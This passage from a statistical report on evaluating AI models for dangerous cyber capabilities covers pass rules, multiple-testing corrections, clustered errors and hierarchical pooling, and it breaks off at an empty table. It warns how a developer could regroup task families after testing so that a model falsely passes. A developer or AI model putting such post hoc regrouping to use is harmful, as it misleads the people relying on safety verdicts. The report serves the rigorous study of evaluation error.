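and if the dependence is unknown, it lies between the highest single rate and the sum of all the rates (or 1, if the sum is larger). For a pass/fail decision, evaluators usually compare each route with its own cut-off and refuse a pass if any route reaches it. With a cut-off of 50% for each family, the invented model would not pass, since it is above 50% in families A, B and C.

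This rule matches the form of many capability thresholds. OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity level has two conditions joined by "or". Its High level can also be met in two ways, either by automating entire cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that attackers could use.

The rule's main weakness is that the highest of several uncertain results tends to be too high. If a model has a true success rate of 40% on each of eight routes and is tested with 50 independent runs per route, its highest observed rate will be about 50% on average, and at least one route will reach the 50% cut-off in 56% of evaluations. The result also depends on how the evaluators divide the suite into routes. If they treat each of the 40 tasks as a route, a single easy task can decide the verdict. That division makes sense only if each task represents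 a way to cause harm on its own.

Most real threats combine the last two rules, because an attacker has several routes, each with several steps. Irregular's sets of minimum requirements have this structure. To apply it to the invented suite, suppose that one kind of attack needs the skills in families A, C and F, and another needs those in B and G. The weakest step limits the first attack to 28% and the second to 18%. The model's 80% in family A doesn't make the first attack likely, because the attack also needs skills the model is weaker in. Its 8% in family H affects neither attack, because neither needs those skills.

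### Why per-task error is not suite-level error

If one positive test is enough to refuse a model a pass, the evaluation as a whole can have a much higher false alarm rate than each test. For example, a developer might test 20 possible routes to harm, with a 5% chance of a false alarm on each test. If the tests are independent, a harmless model gets through all 20 without a false alarm 0.95²⁰ = 36% of the time, so at least one false alarm occurs 64% of the time. The rate is lower if the tests tend to err together, and it stays at 5% if they always do.

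When a developer acts only if every indicator is positive, false passes accumulate. Suppose there are five indicators, and each detects 80% of dangerous models. If they are independent, all five fire for only 0.8⁵ = 33% of dangerous models, so about two in three falsely pass. Even if the indicators always miss the same models, one dangerous model in five still passes. To detect 80% of dangerous models with five independent indicators, each would have to detect about 96%. The FDA similarly warns that when a drug trial needs two positive results, 80% power on each leaves only 64% on both, and it suggests about 90% on each.

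OpenAI applied such a rule when it assessed the cybersecurity capabilities of its Codex models. The company reviewed past incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale up the damage or avoid discovery. It matched each skill to a benchmark and treated excellent results on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for the High level. In December 2025, it judged GPT-5.2-Codex to be below High because the model lacked consistency. GPT-5.3-Codex then reached the cut-offs on all three benchmarks. OpenAI wasn't certain that this model had the dangerous capability, but treated the model as High because the company could no longer rule the capability out.

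A rule that requires all three skills is consistent with a threshold that has two alternative conditions, as long as both kinds of attack need all three. The evidence that they do comes from attacks that people carried out. If a human operator could supply the consistency a model lacks, the rule would be too lenient.

The individual results were also less decisive than the change of verdict suggests. On CVE-Bench, the benchmark for consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%, each with three runs on 34 tasks. Chance variation between runs alone could give the difference a standard error of up to 4.5 points, so the 3-point gain is weak evidence that the newer model was more consistent. The evidence from the cyber range was stronger, where GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12 of 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex solved 8.

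Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. If OpenAI had also required success on this benchmark, the model would have stayed below High. Under an "all must fire" rule, each added indicator makes a dangerous model more likely to be rated below the threshold, so the developer should be able to explain why an attack would be impossible without the skill that indicator measures.

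### When multiple tests need a correction

A correction for multiple tests makes each test stricter so that the whole set has an acceptable error rate. Whether a correction is necessary depends on what a pass requires. In the table, the error to limit is a false pass.

| What makes the model dangerous | What the evaluators must do to pass it | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Any one route | Rule out every route | None |
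| All the steps together | Rule out one step that they named in advance | None |
| All the steps together | Rule out at least one step, whichever it turns out to be | Bonferroni, Holm or similar |

Evaluators start by assuming that the model is dangerous (the null hypothesis). They pass it only if its results would be unlikely under that assumption. A test at the 5% level has at most a 5% chance of passing a dangerous model.

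If any single route is enough to make a model dangerous, the evaluators have to rule out all of them. This is an intersection-union test, which Berger introduced in 1982. *Familial inference* (2022) defines it as a test that rejects the overall null hypothesis only if every individual null hypothesis is rejected. Suppose that a model is dangerous on route 3 and harmless on the others. It can pass only if the test of route 3 wrongly rules out that route, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other tests can't raise that figure, because the model has to pass them too. The argument holds for any number of routes and any dependence between them.

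Requiring a model to pass every test causes more false alarms. If the tests are independent and each has an 80% chance of clearing a route that is truly safe, a model that is safe on all eight routes passes only 17% of the time. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) cites work suggesting that researchers may respond by loosening the tests. This looks safe because, as *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) explains, when two null hypotheses are both true and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting both is only α², where α is the error rate of each test. At α = 5%, that is 0.25%.

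But this assumes that the model is dangerous on both routes. With two routes, a developer could raise α to 22% and keep the chance of passing such a model at about 5%, since 0.22² is about 0.05. A model that was dangerous on one route and clearly harmless on the other would then pass up to 22% of the time. The FDA does not accept looser tests when a drug has to succeed on every endpoint. More runs per route are the better solution. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024), a paper on experiments with software products, similarly recommends adjusting the power of the tests but not the significance level when every test must succeed.

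The calculation changes if the attack needs every step. The model then passes if there is even one step it can't do, so evaluators who test five steps have five chances to pass it by mistake. If the model can do all five, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly ruling out its step, the chance of a false pass is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so with five tests and a 5% limit, each test's p-value must be at most 1%. The p-value is the chance of results at least this reassuring if the danger were real. Holm's procedure orders the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5%/5, the next with 5%/4, and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large. If the p-values are 0.008, 0.012, 0.03, 0.20 and 0.60, Bonferroni rules out the danger only for the first test, since the other p-values are above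 0.01. Holm also rules it out for the second, because 0.012 is below 0.0125, and then stops.

Both procedures always agree on whether at least one step is missing, because they treat the smallest p-value the same way. Holm may identify more of the missing steps, which is useful to a developer because a verdict that rests on two missing steps still holds if attackers find a way to supply one of them.

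Evaluators can avoid the correction by naming the critical step before testing. *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections* (2024) explains that several tests of one joint hypothesis give several opportunities for error, but a single test of a single hypothesis gives only one. In the invented suite, family H has 4 successes in 50 runs. Suppose an attack is practical only if the model succeeds at least 20% of the time at each step. If the runs are independent, a model with a true rate of 20% would score this low only 1.9% of the time. Assuming independence makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 1.9% figure meets a 5% level if the developer named family H as the critical step in advance. If the developer picked it because it had the lowest score of the eight, the result doesn't meet the required level of 5%/8 = 0.6%.

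*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) proposes Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. It treats each evaluation as an attempt to rule out a capability rate at or above a safety limit, as this report does. But when release requires every capability to be absent, the intersection-union argument makes these corrections unnecessary.

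The corrections make sense if the evaluators publish a separate claim about each capability. If a model has ten capabilities right at the limit, and each independent test has a 5% chance of wrongly declaring one absent, there is a 40% chance that at least one published claim is false. Someone who relies on that claim could be misled, even though the developer would almost never clear all ten and release the model. A Bonferroni correction would lower that chance to 0.5% for each test, which requires about 1.8 times as many runs per capability for a model that never succeeds.

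The Simes correction suits an attack that needs every step. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 5%/m, the second smallest with twice that, and so on, up to 5% for the largest. If any p-value is at or below its threshold, the evaluators can conclude that at least one step is missing. Five p-values between 0.03 and 0.045 would satisfy Simes, because the largest is below 0.05, but none would satisfy Bonferroni. The evaluators would then know that a step is missing but not which one. Simes also requires the tests to be independent or to have suitably correlated errors, whereas Bonferroni works under any dependence.

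Corrections for multiple tests can be harmful when the tests assume the model is safe and raise an alarm only on strong evidence of danger. With 20 such tests, Bonferroni reduces the chance of any false alarm from 64% to about 5%, but a test that would have caught a dangerous model 80% of the time now catches it only about 37% of the time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), which covers studies of how much AI helps people cause harm, warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni "can hide real risks" and recommends publishing both corrected and uncorrected p-values. It also advises researchers to test whether the effect is within limits set beforehand, rather than treat the absence of a significant effect as evidence of safety.

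### One number or a profile

Some researchers object to combining the results at all. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates how far a model can help someone misuse it, and divides the process into stages. It measures hazardous knowledge on a statistical ability scale, resistance to repeated manipulation on a scale from 0 to 100, and harm as a pair of numbers: how often the model withholds harmful content and how severe the content is when it doesn't. These measures have different units, and higher numbers mean more danger on some and less on others, so the paper reports them side by side and never adds them up.

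Their results support keeping the measures separate. Across 12 commercial models, the correlations between knowledge, resistance and severity were only 0.33 to 0.56. Averaging within one stage could also mislead, since Claude Opus 4 scored 97 for resistance on biology but 82 on chemistry, the subject it knew more about. Models could also get similar resistance scores for different reasons, such as failing to recognize the manipulation or recognizing it and leaking content anyway.

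Jin and colleagues calculate one combined figure, expected harm, by multiplying the share of requests that the model answers by the average severity of its answers. A model that answers 5% of requests, with an average severity of 80, has an expected harm of 4, and so does a model that answers 80% of requests with an average severity of 5. But the first model is far more useful to an attacker who can ask 100 times.

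A profile alone doesn't settle whether a model passes, because two people could look at the same four numbers and reach opposite verdicts. Any decision uses some rule, and if the rule isn't written down, nobody can check it or estimate how often it goes wrong. A rule can combine the results without adding them. For example, a developer could fail a model if its knowledge and the severity of its answers both reach cut-offs set in their own units. This is an every-step rule with two steps, and it doesn't require converting between the two scales.

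The resistance score would stay out of that rule, because it measures how well a model's safeguards work rather than what the model can do. OpenAI also separates the two, counting refusals as successes in capability tests so that a model doesn't look less capable just because it declined to answer.

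## Compute the error at the level of the suite

The hypothetical developer averages its results and gets 42%. To pass the model, it has to show that the true mean is below the 50% cut-off, and whether 42% is low enough to show this depends on the standard error. The developer could calculate the standard error from the same 400 runs in four ways, only two of which would let the model pass.

Chance causes a false pass only by making the measured score too low, so the developer needs only an upper bound. For a one-sided 95% bound, the developer adds 1.645 standard errors to the score, rather than the 1.96 used for a two-sided interval. If the bound is below 50%, the developer has ruled out a true score of 50% or higher at 95% confidence.

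| What the developer treats as the sample | Standard error | Upper bound | Rules out 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of these 40 tasks | 0.019 | 45% | Yes |
| 400 unrelated runs | 0.025 | 46% | Yes |
| 40 unrelated tasks | 0.055 | 51% | No |
| 8 unrelated families | 0.086 | 58% | No |

### Which question each standard error answers

The smallest figure, 0.019, is the error on benchmark accuracy, so it applies only to these 40 tasks. The second figure comes from the formula for a single proportion:

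√( 0.42 × 0.58 / 400 ) = 0.025

This would be correct if the model had attempted 400 unrelated tasks once each, but the developer's suite is different, so the figure doesn't apply to it. The figure can look like the careful choice because it is larger than 0.019. However, it counts ten runs of one task as ten separate pieces of evidence about tasks in general. Miller warns against this mistake, but it is easy to make. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) cites his warning, yet its own formula for confidence intervals divides by the total number of runs.

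Treating the 40 tasks as the sample gives 0.055, the error on generalized accuracy if the developer had written each task independently of the others. But it wrote them in families of five. The last figure allows for this by using the eight family rates as the data. Their standard deviation is 0.243, so the standard error is

0.243 / √8 = 0.086

This shows how much the score might have changed if the developer had written eight other families, which is what matters when the threshold covers more than the suite tests.

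Eight numbers are too few to estimate a standard deviation well, so the developer also needs a larger multiplier than 1.645. This multiplier usually comes from the t distribution and depends on the degrees of freedom, which here is the number of families minus one. With 7 degrees of freedom, the multiplier is 1.895, and the upper bound is 0.42 + 1.895 × 0.086 = 0.58, or 58%. The developer still has a best estimate of 42% but cannot rule out that the model is above the cut-off.

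### The clustered standard error

Miller introduced this kind of calculation to language model evaluation in 2024, borrowing it from the social sciences, where researchers often survey several people from the same village or school. A clustered standard error is one that allows for results within a group being alike. For an average, Miller's formula is equivalent to

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ_c ( Σ_i (s_ic − s̄) )² )

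where n is the number of tasks, s_ic is the model's success rate on task i of family c, and s̄ is the mean over all tasks. The inner sum adds up how far the tasks of one family are above or below the mean. The outer sum adds the squares of these totals over all families.

In family A, the five tasks average 0.80, which is 0.38 above the mean. Their deviations add up to 5 × 0.38 = 1.9, and the square is 3.61. Family D is only 0.04 above the mean, so it contributes (5 × 0.04)² = 0.04. The squares for all eight families add up to 10.36, so the standard error is √10.36 / 40 = 0.080. Family A contributes about a third of the 10.36 because its deviations don't cancel before the squaring, as they mostly would if the tasks in a family were unrelated.

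The result is slightly below 0.086 because the formula measures the families' deviations from their own average, which is always closer to them than the true mean. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, describes the usual correction. For a simple average, it multiplies the squared standard error by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of groups. With eight families the factor is 8/7, which raises the standard error from 0.080 to 0.086. With several hundred groups the correction would make almost no difference.

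Miller found that the adjustment ranged from minor to very large on real tests. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. It was 1.88 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same math problems in several languages, and only 1.10 times as large on RACE-H, another reading test. The two standard errors are the same when results within a group are unrelated, and each group counts as a single observation when its results are always identical.

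### Intra-cluster correlation and the design effect

The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, measures how alike the tasks in a family are. It is the share of the variation between tasks that comes from differences between families:

ρ = σ²_between / ( σ²_between + σ²_within )

Here σ²_within is the variance of task results inside a family, about 0.085 in the invented suite. The variance of the eight observed family rates is 0.059, but part of that is noise from having only five tasks per family. Subtracting this part gives σ²_between = 0.059 − 0.085/5 = 0.042. The correlation is therefore 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.085) = 0.33. It would be 0 if families made no difference and 1 if all tasks in a family gave the same result.

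The design effect uses ρ to show how much precision the grouping costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tasks per family. For the invented suite it is 1 + 4 × 0.33 = 2.3. The variance of the score is 2.3 times what 40 unrelated tasks would give, and the standard error is √2.3, or about 1.5, times as large.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, expresses the same loss as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give equal precision. The 40 tasks are worth 40 / 2.3, or about 17, unrelated ones. The 400 runs are worth even less compared with their number:

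0.42 × 0.58 / 0.086² = 33

So 33 unrelated tasks, attempted once each, would have told the developer as much about the model's general ability as its 400 runs did.

Even a low correlation matters if families are large. With 50 tasks per family and ρ of only 0.03, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.03 ≈ 2.5, slightly higher than in the invented suite. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that ignoring groups can cause enormous errors when the groups are large, even if the correlations are very small.

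Developers can't assume a typical value of ρ either, because it varies widely. Qiu (2026) measured it on two benchmarks in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. In GSM-Symbolic, which makes many variants of each school math problem from a template, templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in a small math model's success. In SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks from 12 code repositories, repositories accounted for only 3.4% of the variation in a typical AI system's success.

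Qiu also repeatedly drew 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic to see how much the score varied. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. The usual 95% intervals, which treat every problem as independent, were about equally wide in both cases, but the proportion that contained the true score fell from 99% to 51%.

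### More runs, more tasks or more families

A developer that wants a smaller error has to decide what to add to the suite. The variance of the score is a sum of three parts:

variance = σ²_F / F + σ²_T / (F × m) + σ²_R / (F × m × k)

F is the number of families, m the number of tasks per family and k the number of runs per task. The three variances describe how much families differ from each other (σ²_F), how much tasks differ within a family (σ²_T), and how much runs of the same task differ (σ²_R). For the invented suite, this gives

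0.042/8 + 0.071/40 + 0.138/400 = 0.0053 + 0.0018 + 0.0003 = 0.0074

and the square root is 0.086 again. Families contribute about 71% of the variance, tasks 24% and runs 5%. More runs can reduce only that last 5%, since k appears only in the third term. More tasks per family reduce the second and third terms, and more families reduce all three.

The table shows what other designs would have achieved with the same variances and a score of 42%.

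| Families × tasks × runs | Total runs | Standard error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 5 × 1 | 40 | 0.103 | 61% |
| 8 × 5 × 10 (the invented suite) | 400 | 0.086 | 58% |
| 8 × 5 × 100 | 4,000 | 0.084 | 58% |
| 8 × 10 × 5 | 400 | 0.081 | 57% |
| 16 × 5 × 5 | 400 | 0.062 | 53% |
| 40 × 1 × 10 | 400 | 0.056 | 51% |

Increasing the number of runs from 400 to 4,000 would leave the developer's upper bound the same to the nearest percent. Doubling the number of families and halving the runs per task would lower the bound by five points without any extra runs. To rule out 50%, the developer would need about 27 families of five tasks, with ten runs per task, assuming the score stayed at 42%. Runs take little effort and new families take experts weeks to write, which is probably why suites tend to have too many runs and too few families.

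Miller makes the same point about runs with a simpler example, in which the questions are unrelated and their success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one run per question, two runs reduce the variance by a third, four by half, and six by five ninths. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs among tasks when the variance between tasks is five times the variance between runs. The standard error is 68% lower with 100 tasks run four times each than with ten tasks run 40 times each. Adding more tasks of the same kind can reduce the error much less, though. In Qiu's GSM-Symbolic example, going from five to ten problems per template lowered the standard deviation by only about 2%.

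Extra runs help more when a model's results vary a lot between runs of the same question. Mustahsan and colleagues ran each question in GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, 64 times and calculated the share of variation that came from differences between questions. On the hardest level, this share was 30% for GPT-4o, so most of the variation was between runs of the same question, and 63% for GPT-5. In the invented suite, it is 45%.

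More runs also reduce the error on benchmark accuracy, and they can help a developer compare a new model with its predecessor. When two models attempt the same tasks, differences in task difficulty largely cancel out, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that chance variation between runs is then usually the larger source of error. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, an ordinary comparison of a typical pair of models can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over repeated runs lowers this to between 2 and 4 points. So the developer might be confident that its new model is better at hacking than the last one and still not know whether it is below the threshold.

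Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, to make the runs agree. In an example with true/false questions and evenly spread success rates, removing all randomness turns each rate into either 0 or 1. The variation between runs disappears, but the variation between questions triples, and more runs can't reduce that. The developer would also be testing the model at a setting that attackers don't have to use.

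### Why the usual intervals fail on small suites

The multipliers 1.645 and 1.96 come from the normal distribution. Under the central limit theorem (CLT), averages tend to follow this bell-shaped curve when they combine a large number of independent results. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well intervals based on the CLT work on small evaluations. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, simulated 200 evaluations at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in total. They then counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate.

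With 100 independent questions, 95% normal intervals missed the true rate 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, and they did worse on smaller evaluations. Two other methods performed well at every size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one for independent questions. The Wilson interval shifts the center toward 50% and never goes below 0% or above 100%. A simple Bayesian interval starts by treating all success rates as equally likely and updates on the results.

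They then simulated questions in groups, with each group's success rate varying around the model's overall rate. On small evaluations, normal intervals contained the true rate too rarely, even with clustered standard errors. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the groups had the right coverage at all sizes, so they recommend it for grouped questions. It is a simple hierarchical model, the kind of model used in the next step.

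The Bayesian method had an advantage in this comparison because the simulation scattered the group rates exactly as the method assumed. The rates in real task families may be scattered differently. Bowyer and colleagues also tested the method when the models' overall rates followed a different pattern from the one it assumed, and its coverage was still close to correct.

Bowyer and colleagues also wrote that they knew of no readily available non-Bayesian method for grouped questions. Anglin's simulations suggest that one exists. Anglin simulated a classifier that judges several texts from each person and is more accurate on some people's writing than on others'. The Wilson interval worked well once Anglin replaced the number of texts with the effective sample size and then reduced that further to allow for the small number of people. With both adjustments, the similar Agresti-Coull interval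 contained the true rate 94.7% of the time for 20 people with about 30 texts each, compared with 93.0% without the adjustment for the small number of people.

For the invented suite, the second reduction lowers the effective sample size from 33 runs to 33 × (1.645/1.895)² = 25. The Wilson formula with 25 observations and a success rate of 42% gives an upper bound of 58%, the same bound as the t distribution gives.

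That agreement is reassuring, because Bowyer and colleagues also have doubts about the t distribution. When they compared two models on a handful of questions, t intervals had better coverage than normal intervals but were too wide to be useful. The data in that comparison were single successes and failures, whereas the invented developer has eight family rates, each averaged over 50 runs, which suit the t distribution better. The problem would return if a family rate were near 0% or 100%.

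### Resampling the families

The bootstrap estimates the error by resampling the data instead of using a formula. The developer draws eight families at random from its eight, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the tasks and runs of each family it draws, and calculates the mean. It repeats this several thousand times and uses the 95th percentile of the means as the upper bound.

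The bootstrap has to draw whole families, because drawing individual runs would treat them as unrelated and give about 46% again. The *evalci* library has a function that resamples whole groups for this reason. The bootstrap is most useful for results that have no simple formula for the standard error, such as the difficulty level at which a model's success rate falls to 10%.

For the invented suite, the bootstrap over families gives an upper bound of about 55%, three points below the t distribution's. This is too low because the bootstrap omits the factor of 8/7 and doesn't allow for the uncertainty in estimating the true spread from only eight families. An average draw contains about five different families, a third of draws omit family H, and no draw can include a kind of task that the developer never wrote.

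Qiu tested this weakness on 40 SWE-bench tasks, five from each of eight repositories, which is the same layout as the invented suite. The 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score 91% of the time. With two repositories of 20 tasks each, they contained it 53% of the time, and with a single repository they never did, because every redraw gave the same result. The correlation within repositories was small, so this was a fairly easy case. In Anglin's simulation with about 30 texts per person, the basic version's intervals contained the true rate less than 90% of the time when there were fewer than 20 people.

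Anglin got better results by also redrawing each chosen person's texts and adding one imaginary person with one success and one failure. With 20 people, this gave 94.7% coverage, compared with 91.7% from redrawing only the people. With about three texts per person, the extra redrawing made the intervals wider than necessary.

Qiu proposes estimating ρ from other data, such as earlier models' results, and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On the designs with few groups, this restored coverage to between 93% and 98%. It worked even for a single repository, where the bootstrap had failed completely. The invented developer could use this method if it had tested an earlier model on a suite with more families. Results from the same eight families wouldn't help much, because they contain no information about other families.

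The correction worked for single attempts but not for repeated ones. When Qiu scored success within 16 attempts, the widened intervals covered the true score only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. If the invented developer reported that its model solved 82.5% of tasks within ten attempts, it couldn't simply reuse the design effect of 2.3.

### What counts as a family

All of this depends on knowing which tasks belong together, which is often unclear. Two tasks may need different skills but attack the same software or come from the same author. MacKinnon and colleagues' method allows results within a group to be related in any way, but it requires results in different groups to be unrelated. Two task families should therefore count as one group if a single faulty tool could lower the scores of both.

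Suppose one person wrote families A and B, another C and D, a third E and F, and a fourth G and H. If these authors have strong habits, the suite effectively has four families, with success rates of 73%, 50%, 32% and 13%. The standard error rises to 0.128 and the multiplier to 2.353, which gives an upper bound of 72%.

Suppose a developer wants a pass and groups the families after seeing the results. It could pair the strongest with the weakest, A with H, B with G, C with F and D with E, and find some skill that each pair shares. The four rates would then be 44%, 42%, 41% and 41%. They hardly differ, so the upper bound would be 44% and the model would pass. The developer should therefore write down the families and the cut-off before testing.

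The widest grouping isn't always the right one. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that the choice depends on how researchers obtained their sample, and that they can't make it from the data alone. They simulated a population of 100 groups in which a treatment had opposite effects in different groups, and sampled individuals at random from all of them. The clustered standard error was 25 times the ordinary one, but the ordinary one was correct. Sampling is a reason to cluster when the population contains groups that are missing from the sample.

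The invented suite's error depends on whether other families exist. If the policy named exactly eight kinds of attack and the developer wrote one family for each, differences between families would no longer add error, although the choice of tasks within each family still would. The standard error would fall to 0.046 and the upper bound to 49.8%, just low enough to pass. If there were ten kinds of attack and the developer had picked eight at random, the finite-population correction would multiply the family term by 1 − 8/10, removing most of it and leaving a standard error of 0.056. Qiu found that predictions of the score's spread were wrong by 13% to 35% without this correction, because real benchmarks often include a large share of the available groups.

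However, a developer should be suspicious of a short list of attacks that is claimed to be complete. Attackers aren't limited to the kinds of attack listed in a policy, and the claim that nothing is missing turns a bound of 58% into a pass.

Difficulty can also look like a family effect. Qiu divided MATH-500, a set of math problems, into 35 groups by subject and difficulty. When each sample used only 12 of the groups, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time. When every sample had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, the intervals contained it 99% of the time, so the groups mattered only because the mix had varied between samples. Evaluators who know what mix of difficulty the threshold implies can fix that mix in advance, then define families by what still varies, such as the target software or the author.

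If the suite has no labels, software can suggest some. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) converted test prompts into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when texts have similar meanings. They grouped nearby prompts and used the results to determine the number of groups. On four sets of attacks against language models, treating every prompt as independent overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. On one of the four, the software's groups predicted results better than groups labeled by people, which suggests that sharp boundaries between groups can be a poor fit.

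Text similarity is only a rough guide for cyber tasks. Tasks with nearly identical instructions may involve very different flaws, and tasks with no wording in common may depend on cracking the same kind of password. The method also assumes that all prompts in a group have the same success rate, which is untrue of the invented families because they mix easy and hard tasks. It is better suited to finding near-duplicates that the task authors missed than to replacing their judgment about which skills a task needs.

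When two groupings still seem equally reasonable, the developer can calculate the upper bound for both and require each to be below the cut-off. This makes a false pass less likely but causes more false alarms. For the invented suite, the upper bound is 58% with eight families and 72% with four authors, and the model doesn't pass either way.

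## Fit a hierarchical model when tasks differ

A hierarchical model uses the results in each task family to inform the estimates for the others. This can help the hypothetical developer estimate how likely the AI model is to be above the cut-off and judge how far to trust the 80% in family A, which comes from only five tasks. The developer's upper bound of 58% doesn't show either of these.

### Runs inside tasks inside families

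A hierarchical model for the invented suite can be written in five lines. The symbol ~ means "follows this distribution", i indexes the tasks in a family, and j indexes the families.

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s_ij ~ Binomial(10, p_ij) | The AI model succeeds s_ij times in ten runs of a task, with the same chance p_ij on every run |
| logit(p_ij) ~ Normal(φ_j, τ²) | Tasks vary around their family's level φ_j, with standard deviation τ |
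| φ_j ~ Normal(μ, σ²) | Families vary around the overall level μ, with standard deviation σ |
| μ ~ Normal(0, 1.5²) | Prior for the overall level |
| σ, τ ~ Half-Normal(2) | Priors for the two spreads, which can't be negative and are probably below 4 |

The logit of a success rate p is log(p / (1 − p)). It is 0 for a rate of 50%, about 2.2 for 90% and about −2.2 for 10%. The model uses logits because a bell curve on the rates themselves would allow rates below 0% or above 100%.

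The first three lines describe how the results arise. Runs of the same task are similar because they share p_ij, and tasks in the same family are similar because they share φ_j. The clustered standard error also accounts for this similarity, but it doesn't provide estimates for individual tasks and families.

A prior is the probability distribution the developer assigns to a quantity before seeing the data. Software combines the priors with the 400 results and returns thousands of sets of values for the unknown quantities. More plausible values appear more often in these sets.

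A very wide prior on the logit scale favors success rates near 0% or 100%, so it isn't neutral. With 1.5 in the fourth line, the developer assumes a 5% chance that the typical task has a success rate below 5% or above 95%. Replacing 1.5 with 10 would raise that chance to 77%.

The developer should report the mean success rate over all tasks, not the rate at the overall level μ. That level describes a task in the middle of the difficulty range, which in the invented suite has a success rate of only about 35%. The mean over all tasks is 42%, because the easy tasks raise the average. Comparing the 35% with the 50% cut-off would make the AI model look safer than it is. To estimate the mean, the software should simulate new families and tasks from each set of plausible values and average their success rates.

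### Partial pooling

A simpler version of the calculation works directly with success rates and can be done by hand. It moves each family's observed rate part of the way toward the overall mean:

pooled rate = 0.42 + w × (observed rate − 0.42)

w = σ²_between / ( σ²_between + σ²_within / 5 ) = 0.042 / (0.042 + 0.017) = 0.71

The weight w is the share of the variation in observed family rates that comes from real differences between families. The rest is noise from having only five tasks in each family. For family A, the pooled rate is 0.42 + 0.71 × 0.38 = 0.69.

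| Family | Observed rate | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| C | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| D | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| E | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| F | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| G | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| H | 0.08 | 0.18 |

This is called partial pooling because it falls between complete pooling, which would give every family the same 42% rate, and no pooling, which would leave the observed rates unchanged.

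The adjustment makes sense because the highest observed rate is probably due in part to luck. The family's author may have happened to write five tasks that suit the AI model, and five more tasks of the same kind would probably bring the rate down. Likewise, Family H may contain five unusually hard tasks.

The amount of pooling depends on how much evidence a family has. If family A had the same 80% success rate on only two tasks, its pooled rate would be 61%. With 20 tasks, it would be 77%.

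### Can pooling hide a dangerous family?

Suppose the developer also had a rule that no model passes if its success rate in any family is above 70%. Family A's observed rate of 80% would break the rule, but its pooled rate of 69% would not. A reviewer could reasonably object that pooling has diluted the most alarming result in the suite. A model with one dangerous specialty will have one unusually high family rate, and pooling lowers that rate the most.

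Part of the reply is that the developer shouldn't compare the pooled rate with a limit as if the rate were exact. Its standard error is about 11 percentage points, so there is still a 47% chance that the true rate in family A is above 70%, which is too high for a developer that wants to avoid false passes.

The objection is stronger when the developer already had reason to expect a high score in family A. Partial pooling assumes that the families are exchangeable, meaning that nobody could have predicted which would score high. If the developer had trained the AI model heavily on the kind of attack in family A, the other seven families would be poor evidence about family A. The developer should then analyze family A separately or add a term for the extra training.

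The developer could also replace the bell curve for families with a heavier-tailed distribution. The estimate for an extreme family would then move less toward the mean, because the hierarchical model would assign extreme families a higher probability. But eight families provide little evidence about which distribution is right, so the result would depend largely on the developer's choice.

If success in one task family would be dangerous on its own, the safest course is to apply the limit to that family's observed rate and use pooling only for the overall result. This will cause some false alarms, but adding more tasks to the family would reduce them.

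Pooling can also make the verdict stricter. Suppose an attack needs the skill in family H, and the developer argues that the attack is impractical because the AI model succeeds on less than 20% of attempts in that family. The observed rate is 8%, but with so few tasks, the chance that the true rate is 20% or higher is about 18% before pooling and about 42% after. These figures are rough because a bell curve fits poorly so close to zero, but the developer would need more tasks in family H before relying on that weakness.

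### The chance that the mean is above 50%

With a flat prior, which treats all values of the mean as equally likely beforehand, the probability that the mean for new families exceeds 50% is about 19%. This cut-off is 0.08 above the score, which is 0.93 standard errors given a standard error of 0.086. The probability comes from the upper tail of the t distribution with 7 degrees of freedom.

This probability is more useful than the 58% bound because the developer can weigh it against how bad each of the two mistakes would be. But with only eight families, it depends heavily on what the developer assumed beforehand.

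| Assumption before the test | Chance that the mean exceeds 50% |
|---|---|
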